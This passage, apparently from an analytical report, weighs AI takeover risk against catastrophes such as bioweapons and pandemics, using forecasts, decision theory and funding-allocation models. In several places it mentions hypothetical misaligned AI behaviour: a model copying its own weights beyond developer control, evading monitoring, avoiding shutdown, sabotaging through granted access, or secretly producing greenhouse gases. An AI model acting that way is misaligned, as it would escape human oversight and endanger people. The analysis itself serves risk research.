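The evidence on biology is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and half could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the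 internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models did badly at designing DNA sequences and choosing reagents, and they are now more than a year old.

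AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Together, the two studies suggest that hands-on work was still a serious barrier for beginners in 2025. They provide little evidence about trained biologists, who already have hands-on skills, or about what today's models could do.

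Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) places the model above the lower threshold, CB-1, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, requires a model to do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

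*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that in November Anthropic reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's judgement but doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump before it happened. This worry is reasonable because Anthropic has not said what score would have changed its mind.

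METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, a figure thezvi also reports. Faster research brings forward both catastrophe-scale harms and takeover, but it affects the date of takeover more, because takeover depends on abilities that current systems still lack.

### When forecasters expect the danger

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert forecast is a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median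 year was 2047.

The experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and even odds only in the late 2050s, after allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. They expect serious accidents and attacks much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if a single AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. That suggests a gap of about 15 years between the first major harm and AGI, though an event that kills 50 people is far smaller than a catastrophe.

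This estimate of the gap may be too long, because the panel could be underestimating how fast AI is improving. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos. If Christiano is right that the risk of takeover within three years is high, there would be almost no gap.

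AGI is also an imperfect marker of when takeover risk begins. Takeover might require control of factories and robots, which the definition leaves out. Alternatively, a system might take over through hacking and persuasion before it could do every office job well.

### Agreement over a thousand years

Much of the disagreement between worried participants and sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exchange was about timing. Two months of argument barely narrowed the gap between their median estimates of the risk this century, which moved from 25% to 20% for the worried group and from 0.10% to 0.12% for the sceptics. Both groups thought AI would probably beat humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping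 the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing in that period. The worried group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly.

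This agreement covers a much wider set of outcomes than takeover. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than twenty times their figure for existential catastrophe in that period. Much of the 30% must therefore come later or consist of harms that humanity could recover from, including some catastrophes that don't involve takeover. AI could also become the main force in the world without harming anyone.

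Still, the distant risk matters a great deal to some readers. On the total view, a takeover in 2450 would be almost as bad as one in 2045 if humanity could otherwise last for millions of years. Someone who counts only people alive today would give the 2450 takeover no weight. Discounting hardly mattered over 30 years, but it also becomes decisive here. At 3% a year, the extra 405 years reduce the weight of the harm by a factor of about 190,000.

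The exchange also identified evidence that might bring the groups closer before 2100. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. But even the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap in expectation. A single test would not settle whether the sceptics were right to distrust long chains of theoretical argument and to expect the world to change slowly.

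### Whether work on takeover can wait

Long timelines seem to favour starting with defences against early disasters. Pathogen monitoring, protective equipment and secure power grids take years to build, and people can already misuse AI. If takeover is 30 years away, researchers will have time to study it later, on systems more like the dangerous ones. They might also have AI assistants to do much of the work, and some early disasters might serve as warnings.

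People who wait for clear signs of danger could have only months left to do safety research that takes years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a *takeoff*, a short period in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable. If nobody slows the takeoff down, the model gives a 75% chance of catastrophic failure or loss of control, with three quarters of the hazard in the last three months. Each year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of ability by about 0.36. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, so one extra year of research before the takeoff reduces the probability to 39%, two years to 16% and three to 6%.

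These numbers are illustrations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same 75%, with a takeoff of 18 months, and states that its figures are not estimates of catastrophe risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The model also gives some support to waiting. If a year of research is equally useful whenever it happens before the takeoff, researchers who knew the date could leave the work until shortly before it. Waiting might even be better, because stronger models could make safety research more productive, a possibility *Agreements Have a Clock* allows for.

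But nobody knows when takeover will become possible. In the ten-year example, if it is possible from year 5, it causes a hundred times as many expected deaths as catastrophes do. A planner can therefore treat catastrophes as the larger danger over those ten years only if the chance of takeover becoming possible by year 5 is below about 1%. If that chance is 20%, takeover would cause 40 million expected deaths over the decade, compared with 2 million from catastrophes. Someone could still put catastrophes first if they think the yearly risk of takeover would be far below 1% even once it is possible, or if they expect catastrophes to kill hundreds of millions of people.

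## Whether expected cost is the right measure

Every comparison so far has multiplied a probability by a harm. This leads to strange results when the harm has no upper limit, because a large enough loss outweighs any likely disaster, however improbable the loss. Suppose 10^36 people could one day live across the Milky Way and a takeover would remove 90% of the value of their lives. A takeover with a probability of about one in 10^27 would then have the same expected cost as a disaster certain to kill a billion people.

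### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Philosophers call the willingness to accept such trades *fanaticism*. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it for gains as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some value V so large that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) also includes losses, so that for any such ε and any certain loss l, there is some loss L so large that a chance ε of L is worse. Anyone who ranks risks by expected cost must judge the chance of L to be worse whenever ε × L is greater than l, and such an L always exists unless there is a limit on how bad things can get.

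Few philosophers defend this conclusion. Wilkinson names Blaise Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek as defenders, but says even they mostly accept it only because expected value theory requires it. Nick Bostrom, Nick Beckstead and Amanda Askell have treated fanaticism, or something close to it, as absurd. Bostrom and Beckstead are also among the best-known advocates of giving weight to the far future, so a person can do that without being a fanatic.

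Rejecting fanaticism also has drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a 99.8% chance of a hundred, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than a one in 10^21 chance of living 10^50,000 more years, and dies that night.

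The same reasoning works for losses. A 99.9% chance of ten million deaths seems worse than the certainty of one million, and a 99.8% chance of a hundred million seems worse again. After enough steps, a tiny chance of an enormous loss comes out worse than a million certain deaths. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three options. We can accept this conclusion, which they call recklessness. We can say that at some step a slightly lower probability makes up for any increase in the loss, which they call timidity. Or we can deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. They find timidity about losses especially hard to defend, because each additional year of suffering doesn't seem less bad than the one before.

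Wilkinson adds that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) instead concludes from the devil's offers that people can set decision theory aside when it gives bad results, as they have for most of history.

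This dispute matters much less for AI takeover than it may seem, because most estimates of the probability of takeover aren't tiny. The table shows how bad a takeover would have to be for its expected cost to equal that of a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people.

| Probability of takeover | Harm needed, in lives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 million |
| 5% | 200 million |
| 0.1% | 10 billion |
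| 1 in a million | 10 trillion |
| 1 in a trillion | 10^19 |

If the probability of takeover is 5%, a takeover would only have to be as bad as killing one person in 40 to outweigh catastrophe-scale harms in expected cost. We would need to count vast future populations only if the probability were something like one in a million. Nobody thinks wearing a seat belt is fanatical, although an American's chance of dying in a car accident over the next ten years is only about 0.1%.

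A single researcher might lower the risk of takeover by only one in a billion, even if the total risk is 10%. But a single researcher's chance of preventing a pandemic is also tiny, so small odds are not a reason to prefer one kind of work to the other.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Some writers avoid fanaticism by ignoring any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. Wilkinson traces this idea to the eighteenth-century mathematicians d'Alembert and Buffon, and finds it more recently in work by Nick Smith and Bradley Monton. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses a threshold to answer the devil's offers, but still allows ordinary expected-value reasoning about changes in probability above it.

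A rule that ignores probabilities below one in 10,000 would still count takeover risk, if the sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exchange is a fair guide to it. But that figure covers the rest of the century. Spread evenly, it is about one in 64,000 a year, which is below the threshold. Whether the risk counts therefore depends on whether someone plans for the century or a year at a time, and nothing in the rule justifies preferring either period.

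Ignoring changes in probability below some threshold has a similar problem. If a thousand projects would each lower takeover risk by one in a million, a funder who considered them separately would reject them all, though together they would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. A threshold is most defensible against far-fetched scenarios, such as a takeover with a probability of one in 10^27, where nobody could tell a real probability from an error in the reasoning.

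### Risk aversion

Expected cost treats a 10% chance of a billion deaths as being as bad as 100 million certain deaths. A risk-averse person might find the gamble worse. One simple way to express this is to measure how bad a disaster is by the square of its death toll, so that ten times as many deaths are a hundred times as bad. If only people alive today count, a takeover that kills 4.1 billion is 1,681 times as bad as a disaster that kills 100 million, instead of 41 times. If the disaster has a 10% chance of happening, the break-even probability of takeover falls from 0.24% to 0.006%.

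Squaring the death tolls can reverse the ranking. In the low pair of forecasts, with a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills 820 million and a 0.1% chance of takeover, catastrophes cause four times as many expected deaths. With squared tolls, takeover is worse by a ratio of 1.25 to 1. If a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone, as Greenblatt estimates, the ratio rises to about 1.7 to 1, because squaring gives those cases extra weight.

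In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner study a different effect of risk aversion. They ask how much risk of extinction a planner who cares about human welfare should accept in return for the wealth that AI could bring. In their model, people's consumption grows by 1.75% a year if humans keep making the important decisions. If AI takes over those decisions and is benevolent, growth rises to between 5% and 40%. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies at once. (They call both cases a takeover, though the benevolent one does not fit the definition used here.) The value of consuming C, measured in multiples of what a person needs to survive, is

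u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ is the degree of risk aversion. When θ is 1, this becomes the logarithm of C. Death has a value of zero. If W_AI is the total discounted value of a future with benevolent AI and W_0 the value of a future without the takeover, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is

p = 1 − W_0 / W_AI

With 30% growth under AI and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner would accept a risk of up to 45% if θ is 1, but only about one in 100,000 if θ is 2. The gap is large because u(C) can rise forever if θ is 1 but can never exceed 1 if θ is 2. With that limit, a person who lives far above subsistence is already so close to the maximum that no amount of growth can compensate for a noticeable risk of death. Growiec and Prettner consider 2 the more realistic value. Even if θ is 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10%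 risk of immediate extinction.

The figure of one in 100,000 depends on a questionable assumption, implied by the published results, that people begin with about 47,000 times the consumption they need to survive. If they began with 100 times what they need, the same formulas would give a maximum acceptable risk of about 0.5% when θ is 2. That is still far below most researchers' estimates of the risk, so the general conclusion holds, but the precise figure is not very reliable.

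The model can't be used to rank takeover against other catastrophes, because it leaves out misuse and accidents and compares takeover only with lost growth. But with θ at 2, its formula implies that economic damage counts for very little compared with deaths. A survivor whose consumption falls from 100 to 50 times subsistence loses only about 1% of the value of life. A takeover that left everyone alive and reasonably well fed would also count for very little, unless the loss of power is given its own value.

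It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the heads of leading AI companies are probably less risk-averse than most people, given their past business success. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz complains that the people who bear most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions. Some donors are averse to the risk of spending their money on a danger that never arrives. They might prefer to fund pandemic defences, which are also useful against natural outbreaks, even if they think takeover has the higher expected cost.

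### When the probability is only a range

Calculating expected cost requires a probability of takeover, and there may be no good way to estimate one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that forecasters have neither similar past events nor a theory to base their estimates on. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones happen and how much damage they would do. Forecasts of extinction from AI rest on judgement, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a worried expert's forecast and an unworried superforecaster's differed by a factor of at least 100.

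Forecasters' track records can't settle who is right. The essay compares two hypothetical forecasters, one who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The newsletter reissued the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* and said that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

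One response is to use *imprecise probabilities*, which replace the single number with the whole range that the evidence allows. A comparison is then settled only if the result is the same across the whole range. The table applies this to a takeover risk of 0.1% to 30%, the figures in the low and high pairs of forecasts. Except where stated, a takeover is assumed to kill 4.1 billion people, and only people alive today count.

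| Catastrophe and assumptions | Break-even probability of takeover | Higher expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 1 million deaths | 0.005% | Takeover, across the range |
| 10% chance of 100 million deaths | 0.24% | Depends on the probability |
| 10% chance of 820 million deaths | 2% | Depends on the probability |
| 10% chance of 820 million deaths; takeover kills 1% and does not harm survivors | 100% | Catastrophe, across the range |
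| 10% chance of 820 million deaths and full recovery; takeover also forfeits 90% of a trillion future lives | 0.009% | Takeover, across the range |
| 10% chance of 100 million deaths and 5% of the future; takeover as in the row above | 0.55% | Depends on the probability |

Someone who counts only the living and worries about very large pandemics needs a better estimate of takeover risk to make the comparison, but someone who expects full recovery and counts a trillion future lives does not. The probability of catastrophe is also uncertain. If it ranges from 2% to 10% in the third row, the break-even probability ranges from 0.4% to 2%.

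Many people would rather average over the range than leave the answer open. Suppose someone spreads their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 30%, so that a risk between 0.1% and 1% seems as likely as one between 1% and 10%. The average is then about 5%. Only the average matters for expected cost, so this person should act like someone who is sure of 5%. A defender of imprecise probabilities would object that the evidence doesn't support this spread over any other. The objection is fair, but accepting it leaves the person without guidance in half the rows of the table.

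AI as Normal Technology recommends policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. It opposes restrictions on AI development, arguing that they would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also be beneficial if the risk turns out to be high. The reader is right on the second point, because a policy chosen only for doing good when the risk is negligible could fail when the risk is high, which is when failure would do the most harm. The essay's best answer is a footnote that places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

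### Pathways instead of probabilities

In 2026, Breakthrough Journal published a broader criticism of these estimates. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom, want analysts to examine how a disaster could actually happen and what each calculation assumes. They expect that new dangers will usually resemble old ones and that remedies will be more readily available than the forecasts of doom suggest. They also think the focus on extinction has drawn attention away from more plausible catastrophes.

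The essay's main example is a 2025 RAND study of how AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a cause because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, though there are enough to kill hundreds of millions and perhaps billions. But it found extinction plausible if an AI secretly manufactured enormous quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The essay asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. It concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, since a nuclear holocaust would be unthinkable even if some people survived.

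The criticism of RAND illustrates how much a number can leave out. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) makes a similar point with a story about a maker of mainframe computers. The company's planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops. Even a perfect forecast could have left the company unprepared. Similarly, a government can't tell from a 10% chance of takeover whether to guard data centres, laboratories or armies.

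Studying how a catastrophe would happen can sometimes rule it out. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how scientists on the Manhattan Project feared in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, so the reaction could not sustain itself. But they had a theory of nuclear reactions to work from, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a highly capable AI would try to do.

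Takeover need not kill everyone, so evidence against extinction is weaker evidence against takeover. A reader can accept all of Breakthrough Journal's claims about warheads but reject its view that agents lack volition, and so still worry about takeover.

Studying pathways and estimating probabilities are compatible. Cappelen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the ways in which humanity might survive, consider the problems with each, and then use the results to produce rough probabilities of doom. Growiec and Prettner do something similar with a decision tree. Let p1 be the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p2 that it then takes over the important decisions, p3 that it is misaligned from the start, and p4 that an initially aligned AI can't be corrected when its goals go wrong later. Then

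p(doom) = p1 × p2 × (p3 + (1 − p3) × p4)

With 80% for p1, 50% for p2 and 10% for each of the others, the result is 7.6%. Halving p2 halves the result, and assuming that correction will always be possible reduces it to 4%. The inputs are still guesses, but they are easier to argue about than a single figure for doom because a sceptic can say which step is wrong.

The strongest reply to those who would do without numbers is that a government still has to choose. Suppose a ministry could remove either all takeover risk or a 10% chance of a disaster with 100 million deaths, at the same price. If it counts only expected deaths among people alive today and chooses to prevent the disaster, it is acting as if the probability of takeover were below 0.24%. Leaving that number unstated makes the reasoning harder for others to check and doesn't make the choice more cautious.

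### The rare disasters that cause most of the harm

Catastrophes short of takeover raise the same difficulties, because they vary so much in size. A distribution of deaths is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. Suppose disasters of four sizes are possible over some period, and each is ten times as large as the next smaller one and a fifth as likely.

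| Deaths | Probability | Expected deaths | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 200,000 | 7% |
| 10 million | 4% | 400,000 | 13% |
| 100 million | 0.8% | 800,000 | 27% |
| 1 billion | 0.16% | 1.6 million | 53% |

Four in five disasters would kill a million people each, but together they account for only a fifteenth of the expected deaths. The billion-death disaster, with odds of about one in 600, accounts for more than half. The average disaster kills 12 million people. An analyst who assumed a million each time would underestimate the expected cost of catastrophes by a factor of 12 and put the break-even probability of takeover at 0.006% instead of 0.07%.

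The result depends on how fast probability falls as the death toll rises. If a disaster ten times as large were a tenth as likely, all four disasters would contribute equally to expected deaths. If it were a twentieth as likely, the smallest disaster, with a million deaths, would account for more than half of expected deaths.

Forecasts suggest that the distribution of AI harms has a heavy tail. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 2% chance that AI kills more than 10% of people by then. Killing 10% of people would mean about 16 million times as many deaths as the 50-death threshold, but the probability is only 31 times lower. The two questions aren't closely comparable, but even large corrections would leave most of the expected deaths in the biggest events.

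Harford hopes that forecasts of smaller losses, which people can check, will reveal something about the larger ones. This works for asteroids because the same physics governs large and small impacts. It may fail for AI, since a run of costly cyberattacks is weak evidence of how often someone will release an engineered virus. Averaging past disasters can also understate the harm. In the example, a list of 25 past disasters would have an 85% chance of containing no billion-death event, so its average would probably miss more than half of the harm.

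Dismissing takeover because it is improbable can mean dismissing other serious harms too. A rule that ignored every outcome with a probability below 0.2% would also exclude the billion-death disaster, and with it most of the case for worrying about catastrophes.

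## How to divide research and policy effort

Which danger deserves the next dollar depends on *marginal value*, the reduction in expected cost that one more unit of money or effort would produce. The danger with the larger expected cost doesn't always have the higher marginal value. Money may do more good against a small danger that spending easily reduces than against a large one that it hardly reduces, at least until the easy gains run out.

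### Dividing $10 billion

Suppose takeover has an expected cost of 100 units and catastrophes have an expected cost of 5. Spending reduces the cost of takeover at a rate of 2% per $1 billion and the cost of catastrophes at a rate of 50% per $1 billion. Each further dollar removes the same proportion of whatever cost is left, so the gains shrink. After x billion dollars on takeover and y billion on catastrophes, the remaining cost is

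100 × e^(−0.02x) + 5 × e^(−0.5y)

The first dollar should go to catastrophes, where it reduces the cost at a rate of 5 × 50% = 2.5 units per $1 billion, compared with 100 × 2% = 2 units for takeover. But after about $450 million, the rate for catastrophes has also fallen to 2, and takeover should start to receive money. With a budget of $10 billion, the best split makes the last dollar equally useful on both sides:

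2 × e^(−0.02(10 − y)) = 2.5 × e^(−0.5y)

The solution is y ≈ 0.8, so about $0.8 billion goes to work on catastrophes and $9.2 billion to work on takeover. The split depends heavily on the size of the budget.

| Total budget | Catastrophes | Takeover | Share to catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | 0 | 100% |
| $1 billion | $0.47 billion | $0.53 billion | 47% |
| $10 billion | $0.8 billion | $9.2 billion | 8% |
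| $100 billion | $4.3 billion | $95.7 billion | 4% |

The best split therefore changes as a field grows, even if beliefs about the dangers stay the same. A donor also has to account for what others have already spent, because it is rarely the first to fund a field.

In this example, neglecting takeover, the larger danger, raises the total cost more than neglecting catastrophes does. The best split of $10 billion leaves a total cost of 86.5 units, compared with 86.9 if all the money is spent on takeover risk and 100 if it is all spent on catastrophes.

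If $1 billion removed only 0.2% of the takeover risk, instead of the 2% assumed in the example, work on catastrophes should get $5.1 billion of the $10 billion, although takeover's expected cost would still be twenty times as high. Nobody has measured these rates for either danger, and a reader who is confident that takeover is the greater threat may have no idea whether 0.2% or 2% is closer to the truth.

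### How much to spend in total

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the danger from AI with COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI over the next decade at least that high.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. Let s be the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. At the best level of spending,

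s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of present consumption. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first puts in deliberately low figures. He takes η as 0.01 and δ as 1%. A life worth $10 million, divided by average American consumption of $56,000 a year, gives a V of about 180. Then

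0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

so spending about 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile, even for people who care only about themselves.

The full model gives a much higher baseline, 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, mainly because it assumes that spending works far better. It assumes that half of the risk can be removed and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that portion. These assumptions imply an η of about 0.28 at the best level of spending, instead of 0.01. Spending at that level would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

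More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, the best share to spend falls to 12.5%, because less spending is needed. The share also falls, to 7.2%, if the same spending would eliminate only 20%, because each dollar achieves so little.

Jones also derives the conditions under which a society should spend nothing. Let ξ be the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T the number of years available, and W what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. Spending is not worthwhile if, approximately,

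ξ × T × W < 1

In the baseline, W is 60%, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It drops below 1 if the risk of extinction is below about 0.33%, or if spending is less than a third as effective as Jones assumes. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 would therefore justify no spending in this model.

To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% in 65.1%. These percentages partly reflect the ranges he chose, such as a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Adding one future generation of the same size as the present one raises the baseline share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

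### Adapting the model to disasters that people survive

Jones's model includes only one disaster, which kills everyone. For a disaster that kills a fraction f of people, each person's risk of dying is f × δ, which can replace δ in the formula. A 10% chance that a tenth of people die then justifies the same spending as a 1% chance that everyone dies. For a takeover, replacing f with f + (1 − f) × d also counts the survivors' loss of power, as in the earlier formula.

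The table applies this to three disasters that might happen at the end of a ten-year period, with d set to zero. The last column assumes that 80% of the risk is removable and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable part.

| Disaster | Each person's risk of dying | Best share of GDP, baseline | Best share of GDP, more effective spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance that everyone dies | 1% | 15.8% | 15.1% |
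| 5% chance of a takeover that kills half of people | 2.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth | 0.2% | 0 | 6.3% |

Effectiveness matters most for the catastrophe, where it decides whether to spend anything. For the takeover, a large programme is worthwhile in both columns.

But the zero is misleading because the model has only one kind of spending, while real measures vary widely in cost and effectiveness. A stockpile of masks could be worth buying even if an enormous programme of average quality would not be worth funding, and Shulman and Thornley's package of prevention measures costs far less than the programmes in the table. The model is therefore better at showing that large budgets can be justified than at ruling out small ones.

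### What each kind of work reduces

Some work reduces both kinds of risk. Securing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is the clearest example. A thief who copies them could remove the safeguards and get the model's help with a weapon, and a misaligned model could copy them to computers outside its developer's control. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers both cases in one definition, which includes access or transfer "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor".

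Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends protecting model weights against theft at three stages, when models can help people make known weapons, when they can help make new ones, and when they can automate AI research. By the last stage, Anthropic thinks developers should also be able to stop their own employees, including the chief executive, from using models to cause a catastrophe. Such controls would also protect against a small group seizing power.

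In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) gives two more examples of shared work. A pause in AI development would allow time to prepare for many dangers, and good whistleblower protections would help outsiders find out about them.

| Work | How it reduces catastrophes | How it reduces takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Keeps criminals from stealing a model and removing its safeguards | Keeps a model from copying itself elsewhere |
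| Testing for dangerous abilities | Shows whether a model can help make weapons | Shows whether a model can evade monitoring |
| Slowing development | Allows time to build defences | Allows time for alignment research |
| Pandemic defence | Limits deaths from any pathogen (main effect) | Weakens one threat a hostile AI could use |
| Patching software | Protects hospitals and power grids (main effect) | Closes some routes by which an AI could gain access |
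| Alignment research | Prevents failed takeover attempts and some accidents | Makes AI less likely to seek power (main effect) |

Work that reduces both risks can be the best use of money even when it is not the best way to reduce either one. At the best split in the $10 billion example, further specialised work on either risk reduces the total cost by 1.66 units per $1 billion. Suppose that better security would remove 1.5% of the remaining takeover cost and 15% of the remaining catastrophe cost per $1 billion. It would be less effective than alignment research against takeover and much less effective than pandemic defence against catastrophes. But it would remove 1.25 units of takeover cost and 0.50 units of catastrophe cost, and the total of 1.75 is more than 1.66, so security should get the next dollar.

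Work on one danger can also make the other worse. An AI system that patches a country's software or screens its laboratories could prevent attacks, but it would need access to important computers. Anthropic's policy describes a similar danger, where people rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets and the systems use that access for sabotage. In the example, a defence that halved the expected cost of catastrophes would save 2.5 units, but it would do more harm than good if it raised the expected cost of takeover by more than 2.5%.

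Alignment research can increase the risk of misuse. An AI that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to take over but more useful to a dictator or a terrorist. One commenter on Hutchinson's post suggests that a totalitarian ruler might in turn make takeover by a misaligned system more likely, by handing more power to AI in order to stay in office.

Even slowing development can backfire if only the careful companies do it. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument partly serves to justify Anthropic's own decision to continue, but the problem is real and is a reason to prefer rules that bind every leading developer.

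### What people in the field favour

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed leaders and researchers who planned to attend, and 59 allowed the organisers to publish their answers. The median probability they gave for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. They also rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

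Their strongest preference was for more work on takeovers by humans who use AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. The average score was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more. Work on making the long-term future better scored +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for less. Nearly all of that preference came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those with shorter timelines leaned towards more work on misaligned AI.

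Respondents could also choose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

The respondents may still consider misaligned AI a serious danger. The organisers asked where to direct more effort, and someone could consider misalignment the greatest threat but think that enough people already work on it. The question was also ambiguous. One critic pointed out that some respondents may have wanted every field to grow, while others may have imagined dividing a fixed budget. He also complained that the summit's invitations favoured people with similar views, and that widely read papers circulated to attendees promoted work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that many people had probably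 answered before reading the papers.

William MacAskill ran a smaller survey at the same summit and reported the results in reply to Hutchinson. Sixteen people ranked causes by where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned AI that seeks power
3. AI's effect on how people reason, coordinate and decide, tied with governance after AGI
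5. Biological risk

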